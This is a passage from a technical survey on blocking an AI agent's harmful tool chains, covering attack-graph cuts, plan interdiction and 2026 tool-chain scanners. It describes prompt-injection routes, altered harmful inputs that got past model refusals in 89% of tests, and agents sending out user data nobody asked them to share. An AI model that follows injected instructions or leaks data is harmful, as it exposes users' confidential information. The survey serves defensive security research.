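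The greedy rule does not always find the best arcs to remove. In one example, three accounts lead to the same node, and two equally short routes lead from there to the administrator. The defender can remove two arcs. Removing the first arc of only one route stops none of the accounts, so the greedy rule cuts off two of the accounts instead and leaves the third with its path. Removing the first arc of both routes would have stopped all three.

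One of their exact methods is a version of the exhaustive search that works for label cuts when plans are short. It adds one option at each step: the defender can accept that a starting account keeps its shortest path and move on to the other accounts. If no attack path has more than $l$ steps and the graph has $n$ nodes, the running time grows in proportion to

$$l^{\,b} \binom{b+s-1}{b}\, n$$

The formula grows exponentially with the budget but only linearly with the size of the network. A second method uses the network's tree-like shape and is much faster, but it works only on graphs without cycles.

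The researchers tested these methods on an artificial network with 5,997 nodes and 18,795 arcs. Only 339 of the nodes could reach the administrator. The defender could remove 10 arcs, and there were 5 starting accounts. The table shows the intruder's average chance of success over ten trials, with the computing time in brackets.

| Network | Exact method | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.308 (5.5 s) | 0.483 (0.1 s) |
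| Without cycles | 0.449 (0.007 s) | 0.449 (0.017 s) |
| Without cycles, with duplicate routes added | 0.465 (0.008 s) | 0.566 (0.030 s) |

The greedy rule found the optimal solution in one of the ten trials on the original network, but in all ten after the researchers removed four nodes to eliminate the cycles. An exact method is therefore more worthwhile when the network contains more alternative routes.

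Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, consider a stronger intruder, who also chooses the starting account. This assumption suits an operator who wants a guarantee against the worst case. They express the budget in working time. For example, if checking and removing one right takes an hour, an eight-hour day allows $b = 8$.

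Their methods can handle cycles and find optimal defences on artificial networks with tens of thousands of nodes. One method relies on few nodes having more than one arc leading to higher privileges. Removing one arc from a stretch without branches blocks it as well as removing several would, so the program needs far fewer separate decisions.

An intruder may also be able to try another arc when a step fails. Goel (2023), in *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that finding the best defence against such an intruder is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, and trained neural networks to help search for good defences instead.

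### When administrators refuse

Both papers by Guo and colleagues assume that the defender knows in advance which arcs can be removed. Ngo objects that administrators would have to check every access right by hand to find out, because removing the wrong one can stop people from working. Ngo instead looks for methods that require as few questions as possible.

The first method shows the administrator a complete attack path and asks which of its arcs to remove. It repeats this until no path is left or it reaches a limit on the number of questions. In Ngo's model, the administrator removes arc $e$ from path $p$ with probability

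$$\Pr(e \mid p) = \frac{\text{conf}(e)}{\sum_{e' \in p} \text{conf}(e')}$$

where $\text{conf}(e)$ is a score for how safe it seems to remove that arc. Ngo tested the method on a real organisation's network with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 arcs. The minimum cut had 8 arcs, but even the best strategies needed about 18.5 questions on average, each of which removed one arc. The program chooses the path, but the administrator chooses the arc, which may not belong to any minimum cut.

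With enough questions, this method always closes every path, but only because the simulated administrator has to give up something each time. A real administrator might need every right on a path. On an artificial network of about 10,000 nodes, with a limit of ten questions, the method closed all paths in 459 of 512 trials. An earlier method, which asked about single arcs and accepted refusals, did so in 144. Some of this improvement must come from not allowing the administrator to refuse.

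In Ngo's second method, the administrator reviews one arc at a time and can refuse to remove it. The method assumes that these decisions follow an unknown rule based on features such as the type of right and whether the account is inactive. If the administrator agrees to remove a right, the program treats every right with at least the same risk features as removable too.

The process ends when the removable arcs form a cut, or when the arcs that must stay form a complete path, in which case no acceptable cut exists. For one start and one target in the same real network, the best strategy needed 4.5 questions on average, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule. These administrators were simulated too, so it is still unknown how well the method predicts real decisions.

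An operator who can't estimate what each tool is worth can instead ask the staff which tools they refuse to give up. Take the version of the office assistant in which send_mail can also send the text of a file. If every tool is given a value of 1, two revocation sets tie for the lowest total: web_post with send_mail, and read_file with search_mail. If the staff refuse to give up send_mail, only the second set is left. If they also refuse to give up search_mail, the plan that uses only these two tools cannot be blocked, so no acceptable revocation set exists. The operator learns this after two questions and then has to restrict what one of the two tools may do.

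### What carries over to an agent

An agent's tools and permissions are listed, like access rights in Active Directory, and software outside the language model can enforce their removal. The operator also knows only for some removals how disruptive they would be, so learning from the proposed removals that the operator rejects should be useful here too. When Dunagan and colleagues removed administrator rights from an overly large group, they restored those rights to the accounts that had logged in to the affected machines. An operator could likewise check an agent's usage records and start by keeping the tools it has recently used for legitimate work, although this would miss tools that it rarely needs.

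The special algorithms for tree-like networks matter less for AI agents than for Active Directory. An agent's tools don't follow an organisation chart, and one tool's output can often serve as input to many others, so there is little reason to expect a tree. With a few dozen tools instead of a million arcs, the operator may not need these algorithms anyway. Making the path longer is also a weaker defence against an agent, because an extra tool call may take only seconds. It helps only if each additional step brings a real chance of failure or detection.

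The most important difference is where the graph comes from. In Active Directory, a program can read most arcs from a database, which records, for example, that a group has administrator rights on a computer. But the data has gaps. Heat-ray used only 8.5 days of logins, so it had to assume that people would keep logging in to the same machines. It also left out attacks that exploit software flaws.

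An agent's tool list gives only the names and descriptions of functions. Whether save_attachment followed by web_post leaks a confidential document depends on what the attachment contains, where the first tool stores it and whether the second tool can read that location. No database records these connections, so the operator has to work them out and build the graph before deciding what to cut.

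## Plan interdiction: an opponent who replans

An operator may be able to cut an agent's graph without building it first. Automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, starts from the same kind of preconditions and effects that Jha and colleagues gave their model checker. A planning program, or planner, looks for one plan at a time instead of building the graph.

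In plan interdiction, the opponent is a planner. The defender removes some actions, the planner looks for a harmful plan that still works, and the defender changes which actions are removed until the planner can't find one.

### Describing actions instead of states

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, define a planning task by four sets: the possible facts $F$, the actions $A$, the facts $I$ that are true at the start, and the facts $G$ that make up the goal. Each action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, a set of facts $add(a)$ that it makes true and a set $del(a)$ that it makes false. The action is possible in state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

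$$(s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from $I$ to a state containing $G$.

Modeling the office assistant takes three facts: the agent holds the text of a confidential file, the agent holds a confidential email, and confidential text has left the company. All three are false at the start, and the goal is to make the third true.

| Action | Tool | Precondition | Fact added |
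|---|---|---|---|
| open a file | read_file | none | file held |
| find a message | search_mail | none | email held |
| store an attachment | save_attachment | email held | file held |
| publish a file | web_post | file held | leak |
| mail a file | send_mail | file held | leak |
| forward a message | send_mail | email held | leak |

In this version of the assistant, send_mail can also send the text of a file, so revoking that one tool removes two actions.

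Three facts allow eight states, and each further fact doubles the number. A description with 100 facts fits on a few pages but covers about $10^{30}$ states. The states still form a graph in which every plan is a path, but the planner works out only the parts it needs. A precondition can also list several facts, so planning can express a step that needs both a file and a password.

### The defender's choice and the attacker's reply

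Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013), in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, set up a game in which the defender moves first and buys mitigations. Each mitigation $m$ has a cost $C_m$ and deletes one or more of the attacker's actions. The attacker then chooses the best plan that is left, meaning the one with the highest value of goals achieved minus the cost of the actions. The defender solves

$$\max_{D} \; \sum_{l \in G} V_l\, s_l \;-\; \sum_{m} C_m D_m$$

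where $D_m = 1$ if the defender buys mitigation $m$, $s_l = 1$ if the attacker's best plan achieves goal $l$, and $V_l$ is what this is worth to the defender, normally a negative number. The difficulty lies in $s_l$, because it depends on how the attacker replies to the defender's choice.

With this objective, the defender may decide to tolerate an attack. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) give an example where the best defence leaves a low-value target open because protecting it would cost more than losing it. In the office, blocking every plan costs 6. If a leak would cost the company more than 6, the operator should revoke web_post and send_mail. If it would cost less, the operator should revoke nothing, because a smaller revocation set also has a cost and still allows the leak. An operator who wants to rule out the leak can assign it an extremely high cost, which turns the problem back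 into finding the minimum-cost hitting set.

A defender may also succeed by leaving the attacker only plans that are too expensive to be worthwhile. In one of Letchford and Vorobeychik's examples, the attacker can break into a building or forge an ID card. An agent's tool calls, however, cost an attacker next to nothing, so an operator should not rely on expense to deter attacks.

### Adding one plan at a time

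Written out in full, the problem needs constraints for every possible plan, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore use constraint generation, a standard technique that starts with an incomplete problem and adds constraints only when they turn out to matter:

1. Start with an empty list of plans.
2. Compute the best mitigations, assuming that the attacker has no better reply than the plans on the list.
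3. Delete the actions that these mitigations block, and let a planner compute the attacker's best plan from the remaining actions.
4. If this plan is better for the attacker than the reply assumed in step 2, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round either adds a new plan or ends the search. The number of plans is finite because the model limits their length, so the procedure must end.

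If the office wants to block every harmful plan, step 2 consists of finding the cheapest hitting set for the plans found so far.

| Round | Tools revoked | Cost | Plan that the planner still finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | read_file, web_post |
| 2 | web_post | 2 | search_mail, send_mail |
| 3 | web_post, search_mail | 5 | read_file, send_mail |
| 4 | web_post, send_mail | 6 | none |

In round 4, the operator gives search_mail back. Revoking it was the least disruptive way to block the second plan, but once the operator knows the third plan, revoking send_mail blocks both plans. A procedure that only added tools to the revocation set would have ended with all three tools revoked, or with web_post, search_mail and read_file revoked.

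The planner never finds the fourth minimal plan, which uses search_mail, save_attachment and web_post, because the final revocation set also blocks that plan. Skipping one plan out of four saves little work, but in a large model the planner may need to find only a tiny fraction of all plans.

The result is optimal because step 2 finds the lowest-cost set that blocks some of the plans, and that set can't cost more than the lowest-cost set that blocks them all. The cost in each round is a lower bound, so when a set blocks every plan, no other set that does so can cost less. After round 3, for instance, the operator knows that the full set will cost at least 5. If the planner had found read_file and send_mail in round 2, the costs would have been 2, 4 and 6, with the same final set.

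An auditor can check the lower bound from the three listed plans alone, because blocking all of them costs at least 6. But the auditor has to run a planner again to confirm that no other plan is open.

### Running times, and when the answer is a guarantee

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the method on 20 problems from a 2006 planning competition. The smallest had 46 actions and one goal, and the largest had 490 actions and 27 goals. The defender could delete most actions individually, at a cost of 1 each.

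Most of the problems were too hard to solve when every round used an exact planner. With SGPlan, a fast planner that relies on rules of thumb, the whole calculation took 10 to 100 seconds on all but one problem. This was also far faster than using an exact method to find the attacker's best plan when nothing was blocked. Letchford and Vorobeychik's explanation is that the mitigations chosen in the first round remove so many actions that the remaining planning problems are much easier.

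They also tried a greedy method that blocks one goal after another. It came close to the optimum and used about a tenth as much memory as the optimal method on the larger problems, but it was slower on many of them.

An agent with a few dozen tools has more actions than tools, because one tool can often handle several kinds of data. The number of actions may still fall within the range of these tests, although competition problems are only a rough guide to agents.

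The fast planner can miss the attacker's best plan, and the algorithm may then stop too early. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore check the final result with an exact planner, which usually has to run only once or twice. An operator who wants to rule out harm needs a complete planner, which finds a plan whenever one exists in the model. If the planner runs out of time, the operator has learned nothing about whether the revocation set works.

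Even a complete planner searches only the model, so the guarantee holds for the real agent only if the model includes every action the agent can take.

### How much harder this is than a minimum cut

A computer can find a minimum cut quickly. By contrast, Letchford and Vorobeychik proved that in plan interdiction, deciding whether some set of mitigations gives the defender at least a given value is PSPACE-complete, even if each mitigation deletes only one action. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger.

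Most of this difficulty comes from planning itself. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) proved that a closely related game is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. The game is at least as hard as planning because, if the defender has no moves, the attacker can succeed exactly when a plan exists. It stays within PSPACE because a program can check the defender's options one by one for a remaining plan, reusing the same memory each time.

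The defender's choice does make the problem harder when plans are short. If the length of a plan can grow only polynomially with the size of the model, planning is NP-complete, but Behnke and Steinmetz showed that the game is complete for a higher class called $\Sigma_2^p$. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply fails?" In the notation used for the office, with $k$ as the largest number of tools the operator is willing to revoke, the question is

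$$\exists R,\ |R| \le k \;\; \forall P: \; R \cap P \neq \varnothing$$

The condition is the same as for a hitting set, but nobody has a list of the plans $P$, and finding even one plan that $R$ fails to block can be NP-complete.

Grüne and Wulf (2025), in *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions*, proved the same for many well-known NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem. In each case, finding the fewest elements that block all solutions is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even though every element counts equally. Unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal, no integer program of moderate size can express such a problem, which helps explain why constraint generation builds its program piece by piece.

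| What the defender has to block | Finding one open plan | Finding the best set to remove |
|---|---|---|
| paths, removing single arcs | fast | fast |
| paths, removing tools that open several arcs | fast | NP-hard |
| plans of polynomial length | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The office assistant belongs in the second row, even when described as a planning task. None of its actions makes a fact false, so a planner can apply every possible action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether a leak is among the results. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that when every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false, planning is fast and blocking all plans is NP-complete.

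Many agents should come close to this case, since an agent that has read a document usually keeps its text. But an agent can also delete a file, use up a one-time code or lock an account by entering the wrong password too often. An operator can leave such losses out of the model. The planner may then find some harmful plans that would fail in reality, and the operator may revoke more than necessary, but the planner will not miss a harmful plan because of the omission.

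### Landmarks

Planning researchers use the general term "landmark" for bottlenecks like the web proxy scan in Sheyner's network. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan, and use landmarks to speed up planning. For a defender, a landmark is a cut with a single element, because no plan can succeed if that fact never becomes true.

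Pozanco and colleagues use landmarks against an opponent whose goal is uncertain, such as a fugitive who may leave a city by bus, train or plane. Their program looks for landmarks that all the possible goals share, then plans how to remove one while the opponent still needs it.

The same idea applies to an agent that could do several kinds of harm. Every prompt injection attack, whatever its aim, requires the agent to read text the attacker wrote, so reading that text is a landmark for all such attacks. If the operator revoked every tool that brings in outside text, no injection could reach the agent. But most agents would lose too much if these tools were revoked, and revoking them wouldn't prevent harm that starts with the model's own mistakes.

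Narrower harms can have landmarks that are less disruptive to remove. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, an attacker who wants to send out content of their own choosing needs a plan with both a reading step and a sending step, so removing either step blocks the attack.

The office assistant has no useful landmark. Its harmful plans share no tool, and the only fact they share is the leak itself, so the operator has to revoke two tools. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader notion, the disjunctive action landmark, which is a set of actions such that every plan needs at least one of them. Revocation succeeds when the removed actions form such a set for the harmful plans, so the operator is looking for the least disruptive set that can be removed by revoking the available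 tools and permissions.

Testing whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete in general. Keyder, Richter and Helmert's *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* uses a simplified task, in which actions never make a fact false and the test is fast. The test removes every action that adds the fact, then applies the remaining actions until no new facts become true. If the goal has not been reached, the fact is a landmark of the simplified task. It is also a landmark of the original task, because every plan for the original task works in the simplified one. The test can miss landmarks that exist only because some actions make facts false.

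### Two rules that work only together

Vorobeychik and Pritchard used planning to estimate how often an attacker could read a particular file in a company's network. They generated artificial networks of typical Windows and Linux machines, with software flaws taken from the US National Vulnerability Database. In each network, they randomly selected which flaws the attacker could exploit and which computers had a user whose password the attacker had stolen, with a default probability of 3% per computer for stolen passwords. They measured risk as the proportion of attacks that succeeded.

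They then tested two rules on networks of 100 computers. The first stopped gateway machines from connecting to anything outside their own part of the network. The second stopped servers from opening connections to other machines. Neither rule alone made much difference, but together they lowered the risk by 0.15 on average.

This result, which Vorobeychik and Pritchard call surprising, is what one would expect if most attacks can pass through either kind of machine. If a rule closes one route, the attacker replans along the other. Likewise, in the office, revoking only web_post or only send_mail still allows a leak, while revoking both prevents it. An operator who tests removing one tool at a time could conclude that neither matters.

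In a second experiment, they asked which software flaws a company should fix first. If $S$ is the set of repaired flaws and $R(S)$ the remaining risk, the task is

$$\min_{S} \; |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(S) \le 0.05$$

The method repeatedly picks the flaw whose repair lowers the risk most. Fixing fewer than 10 of the 104 flaws was enough to reach the target. Most of the flaws it picked were on the Windows desktop machines, which had 81 of the 104.

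The optimal set could be even smaller, since this greedy method can overlook repairs that help only in combination. The numbers also depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, such as the share of stolen passwords. At a risk of 5%, one attack in twenty still succeeds. That may be acceptable for a company that can't repair everything, but an operator trying to prevent a leak would want to block every path.

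### Actions that sometimes fail

In classical planning, an action always works if its preconditions are true. Attacks on AI agents are less reliable, because the agent may refuse or ignore an injected instruction. Letchford and Vorobeychik show that this changes little if the attacker can retry as often as needed. An action with cost $C$ that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the planner can treat it as a reliable action with cost $C/p$. If an attempt takes one second and works 5% of the time, the step takes 20 seconds on average. A safeguard that usually works therefore doesn't remove an action from the planning model, unless something limits the number of attempts or a failed attempt raises an alarm.

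For more general uncertainty, researchers model the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several states with known probabilities. The attacker then needs a policy that gives the best action for every state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. Letchford and Vorobeychik's algorithm still works, but it has to list every state, which planning was meant to avoid. It ran out of memory on problems with more than 16 actions.

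A factored Markov decision process avoids listing every state by describing states through facts, with probabilities for how each fact changes. Panda and Vorobeychik developed an interdiction method for this form in *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (2017). In a later paper, *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs*, they simplified the defender's move by giving each action an extra precondition. The defender deletes an action by making its extra precondition false at the start.

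For an AI agent, this precondition would be that a tool is available. The change saves a lot of computing time. A policy covers every possible starting state, so the program computes the attacker's policy once and then looks for the starting state that is best for the defender, instead of solving the attacker's problem again for every set of mitigations. Panda and Vorobeychik tested this on problems with up to 60 facts, and thus up to $2^{60}$ states. But these methods only approximate how well the attacker can do from each starting state, so they don't prove that no harmful plan is left.

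The defender may also lack information about the attacker, such as which accounts the attacker already controls. Panda and Vorobeychik took 500 random samples of the unknown facts and minimised the average loss across them. On average, this gave better results than preparing for the most dangerous attacker. But an operator who wants to rule out a leak can't use the average, because the revocation set has to work in every possible case.

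### Stackelberg planning

In the methods above, the defender picks items from a list. In Stackelberg planning, which Speicher and colleagues introduced, the defender also carries out a plan, whose actions have preconditions, effects and costs. A precondition can require, for example, that a company install a firewall before adding a rule to it.

The result is a list of the best trade-offs between the defender's cost and the cost of the attacker's best reply. An option stays on the list if no other option is at least as good on both counts and better on one. If every tool call costs the attacker 1, the list for the office has only two entries. At a cost of 0 to the operator, a leak takes two calls, and at a cost of 6, no leak is possible. Forcing the attacker to use the three-step plan is not on the list because it requires revoking read_file and send_mail at a cost of 8, which is more than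 the cost of preventing the leak entirely.

To compute the list, the program goes through the states that the defender can bring about and runs an optimal planner in each one. To save time, once it finds a defense that stops the attacker completely, it can ignore any with a higher cost. It can also start its search for the defender's next move with those that would disrupt the attacker's current best plan, because any other move leaves that plan intact. A later paper, *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021), saves more time by reusing results from one of the attacker's planning problems in the next.

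*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to company networks. A fix can have one cost for its first use and another for each later use, which suits measures that cost a lot to develop but little to repeat. An approval step for an agent's outgoing messages would have similar costs, since it takes some effort to build but little to extend to another tool. On artificial networks with an average of five flaws and five possible fixes per computer, the program solved more than half of the problems within 30 minutes for networks of up to 800 computers.

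Their program measures the danger by the chance that the single most promising sequence of attacks succeeds, and it counts the attack as a failure if any step fails. A real attacker could switch to another sequence after a failed step, so the true chance of success may be higher than the calculated one. The two are equal when the calculated chance is zero, because the model then contains no sequence that reaches the attacker's goal.

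Speicher and colleagues generated most of the model automatically. A commercial scanner listed the flaws on each machine, and a public database supplied the effects of each flaw. The user only had to describe which parts of the network could connect to each other, and could then correct the costs and delete impractical fixes.

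## Tool-chain scanners: where an agent's graph comes from

An agent's operator has no public database like the one Speicher and colleagues used for company networks. The tools' code is available, but the language model chooses the order of the calls during the run, so nobody can look it up in advance.

In 2026 several research groups published scanners that identify which tools could feed into which others. They built the scanners to find vulnerabilities, not to compute cuts, and this affects which errors they tolerate.

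### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers a group of tools, such as all the tools for using one mailbox, and publishes each tool's name, description and parameters. The agent's software shows this list to the language model. When the model picks a tool, the software sends the call to the server, which runs the tool's code.

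Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools from GitHub and four public catalogues. They point out that the protocol leaves most security checks to the individual servers, and that a server can check every tool separately and still be unsafe. In one of their examples, a tool that runs commands rejects dangerous ones, but a second tool on the same server can write files, and the two together can defeat the check. Conventional program analysis follows calls between pieces of code, and neither tool's code calls the other's, so it finds no connection between them.

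### Asking about every pair of tools

Zha and colleagues' scanner, SCAN-MCP, draws a graph whose nodes are the tools of one server. A link from tool A to tool B means that A can prepare something for B. The office graph instead had states as nodes and tools as arcs.

The scanner first locates the code behind each tool. It couldn't find the code for about 11% of the tools, so it left them out. A language model then summarises each remaining tool and marks where data enters it and which sensitive operations it performs. It labels both from a fixed list of types, such as untrusted user input, file writing or command execution.

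Next, the language model checks every ordered pair of tools, A and B. It links them if something that A returns or changes could feed into B, or if A could bring about a condition that B needs. At this stage the model works only from the tools' names and summaries, not their code. In a sample of 100 servers, it rejected 79% of the proposed links.

An ordinary program then searches the graph for chains, following fixed rules:

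- The first tool must take in untrusted data.
- The last tool must be able to affect the server or expose it to the network.
- At least one link must carry data.
- The chain may have at most three links, and so at most four tools.

For each chain that passes, a language model proposes a test and the harmful effect the test should produce, and SCAN-MCP reports the chain. SCAN-MCP also reports tools that are dangerous by themselves. Across all servers, it produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about chains.

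Most of these reports are unconfirmed. Zha and colleagues tried to reproduce every report for the 100 sampled servers by hand in an isolated environment. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. When they tried the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier ones, the harmful effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases.

The confirmation rate for chains comes from a small sample. The sample includes no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, although those servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the whole collection.

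Each answer about a pair of tools cost about 0.04 cents on a server with 22 tools. At that price, asking about all 2,070 ordered pairs among 46 tools, the average in the benchmarks of Luo and colleagues, would cost less than a dollar.

### Working backwards from dangerous functions

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite direction. It examined 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Its scanner searches the tools' code for functions on a preset list, which run commands or program code, send web requests, query databases or fill in templates. A tool counts as dangerous only if its input can reach such a function, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. The scanner found 199 dangerous tools.

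The scanner starts at each dangerous tool and works backwards to the tools that could supply its input. It uses fixed rules to link two tools if something the first returns fits a parameter of the second, or if the first stores something that the second can later read or run. The rules produce too many chains, so a language model discards those that don't look like a sensible way to complete a task. The scanner kept 2,388 chains.

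The scanner then tests the chains on the running agent. A language model writes a request that should lead the agent through a chain, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. Finally, the scanner inserts harmful test data, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, and checks whether the dangerous function produces the expected effect.

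Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. In Zha and colleagues' sample, only 19 of 124 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%) did. The number of tools may partly explain the difference, since most MCP servers have fewer than ten, while the applications Wu and colleagues tested had about 50 each and so offered many more combinations. The higher figure is more relevant to an operator, who has to protect a whole agent.

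The scanner found no reliable request for 175 of its chains, but a failed test doesn't prove that a chain is impossible. An operator who wants a guarantee should therefore keep those chains in the graph.

The tests also show why an operator shouldn't delete an arc just because the model tends to refuse harmful inputs. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, now an older model. In a test on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, the original harmful input succeeded in 18% of attempts, but altered versions succeeded in 89%.

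### Deciding what counts as dangerous

The office wants to keep confidential text inside the company. ChainFuzzer's list contains no function made for sending mail, so ChainFuzzer would treat send_mail as dangerous only if the tool's code used a listed function, such as one for web requests. A cut based on that list could miss the leak.

Cui (2026) argues in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* that an operation's danger can't be judged from its name alone. Suppose three tools all run a command. In the first, the agent's input determines the command; in the second, the code replaces that input with a fixed value; and in the third, the code accepts the input only if it is on a list of permitted values. A scanner that looks only for command execution treats all three alike.

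Despite the paper's title, Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, starts from preset categories of operations. These are broader than ChainFuzzer's and include sending messages. For each operation, the scanner draws a separate small graph whose nodes include the data sources that may influence the operation, any visible safeguards and the operation's effect outside the program. It builds these graphs with fixed rules, without a language model, and doesn't join tools into chains.

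In 67 projects, the scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations, and evidence that a relevant source could influence 41% of them. It found such evidence for 84% of file writes, but only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser-control operations, through which an agent can also pass data to other programs.

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was still under review. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or other limits. Many arcs in a graph may therefore be harmless in practice. But Cui warns that a visible safeguard may be incomplete, so an operator should delete an arc only after checking that the safeguard covers every case.

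*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition closer to the office's needs. It defines a source as any function that retrieves the user's data, and an endpoint as any function that shows data to a third party. Under this definition, read_file and search_mail are sources, and web_post and send_mail are endpoints, regardless of which functions their code calls.

They looked for leaks that happen without an attacker, such as when an agent should email one payment date but sends the whole transaction record. They tested five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all with the same language model. In 759 of 2,337 tests of a chain (32%), the agent sent out data that the user hadn't asked it to share and the task didn't require. So a path from a source to an endpoint matters to an operator even if no attacker can reach the agent.

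### False links and missed links

The graph a scanner recovers can include false links and miss real ones. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the scanner reports. Recall is harder to measure because someone first has to find all the real links by hand.

| Work | Precision of links | Recall of links |
|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 98.4% | not measured |
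| Wu and colleagues | 96.5% (714 of 740) | not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | 94.0% (653 of 695) | 90.7% (653 of 720) |

The two kinds of scanner error affect a cut very differently. In the first version of the office assistant, send_mail can only forward messages, and the minimum cut costs 5. If a scanner wrongly reports that send_mail can also send the text of a file, the operator revokes web_post and send_mail at a cost of 6. The office loses one more unit of usefulness than necessary, but no harmful plan remains.

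In the version where send_mail can send both, suppose the scanner misses the link from search_mail to send_mail. The minimum-cost way to block the remaining chains is then to revoke read_file and save_attachment, for a total of 5. That is less than the true minimum of 6, but the agent can still find a confidential message and forward it. The calculation is correct for the incomplete graph, so its result doesn't reveal the missing link.

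Some missed links do no damage. If the scanner had instead overlooked the link from search_mail to save_attachment, the answer would still have been to revoke web_post and send_mail, which also blocks the missed chain. But the operator can't know whether a missed link is harmless.

Lin and colleagues measured their scanner's recall on four test agents with 233 functions in total. The scanner first checks whether the type of data one function returns fits what another accepts, then uses a language model to check whether the connection makes sense. It missed 67 of the 720 real links, mostly because the functions' descriptions didn't mention the connection or the data had an unusual format. If misses were independent, a scanner with this recall would find every link of a three-link chain only about 75% of the time.

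*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5,399 agent programs, gives another estimate of missed risks. Its graph deliberately includes every connection that a program's structure allows, whether or not the agent would use it. Even so, an inspection of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning found 9 missed risks. The causes included tools attached only during the run and custom code that the scanner didn't recognise.

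Of 100 scanner warnings checked, 27 were false alarms. In 25 of these, the path was real but the scanner had misclassified its endpoint, for example by treating a tool that could only read a database as one that could change it. Better descriptions of what each tool can do would therefore prevent many unnecessary removals without hiding any paths.

Security teams have good reason to prefer precision, since someone has to check every report. SCAN-MCP's filters improve precision but also remove real findings. Without them, the scanner reported 96 chains in the 100 sampled servers instead of 20, and Zha and colleagues confirmed 27 instead of 19, so the filters removed at least 8 real chains. The unfiltered version would be safer for computing a cut, even though most of its reports were not confirmed.

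ChainFuzzer's last filter is even riskier for this purpose. It discards chains that an agent would be unlikely to follow in a realistic task, but a prompt-injected agent may take steps that make no sense for the user's task.

### What a scan leaves out

SCAN-MCP's limit of three links keeps the search manageable, but longer chains can exist. In its full set of chain reports, 26% used four tools, the most the limit allows. The 200 ChainFuzzer chains that Wu and colleagues checked by hand averaged 3.7 links, so a limit of three would have excluded some of them.

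SCAN-MCP also analyzes each server separately, while an agent usually combines several. Suppose the office gets its file tool, its mailbox tools and web_post from three different servers. The only harmful chains within a single server run from search_mail to send_mail, directly or through save_attachment. The operator would revoke search_mail at a cost of 3, but the agent could still read a file and publish it on the web. To compute a cut, the operator has to put the tools of all connected servers into one graph.

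That graph may soon be out of date. The Model Context Protocol's developer documentation describes a notification that a server can send when its list of tools changes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may need frequent rechecking if tools change during the run. An operator could instead block every new or changed tool until a new calculation includes it. The graph may also miss routes that don't pass through any listed tool, because a scan of the tools can't find them.

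### From chains to a cut

None of these scanners chooses the least disruptive set of tools to remove. SCAN-MCP adds suggested repairs to its confirmed findings. Wu and colleagues advise developers to restrict what dangerous tools accept, make data transfers between tools explicit, and check where data came from before a dangerous call. Lin and colleagues come closest, suggesting that their graph be checked before release for any path from sensitive data to a third party, but this check doesn't choose which tools to revoke if it finds one.

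Because the scanners use tools as nodes, this step is easier than the label-cut problem. The operator can draw each tool as an arc with the tool's cost, and each link as an arc whose cost is too high for it to be removed. Arcs also run from the start to every source and from every endpoint to the target. Each tool appears on exactly one arc, so an ordinary minimum cut finds the lowest-cost set of tools to revoke. For the office assistant whose send_mail can also send files, that set is web_post and send_mail, with a cost of 6, and a flow of 6 proves that no lower-cost set works.

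This calculation doesn't list chains, so it needs no depth limit. It blocks every chain that the recovered links can form, however long. But the graph no longer distinguishes between different uses of the same tool. Suppose the office adds a translation tool that can receive confidential mail, but a filter lets it pass only public text to web_post. The graph would still contain a path from search_mail through the translation tool to web_post, so the operator might revoke more than necessary.

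Links between pairs of tools also can't express that a step needs the results of several tools at once.

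## Capability hypergraphs: steps that need several things at once

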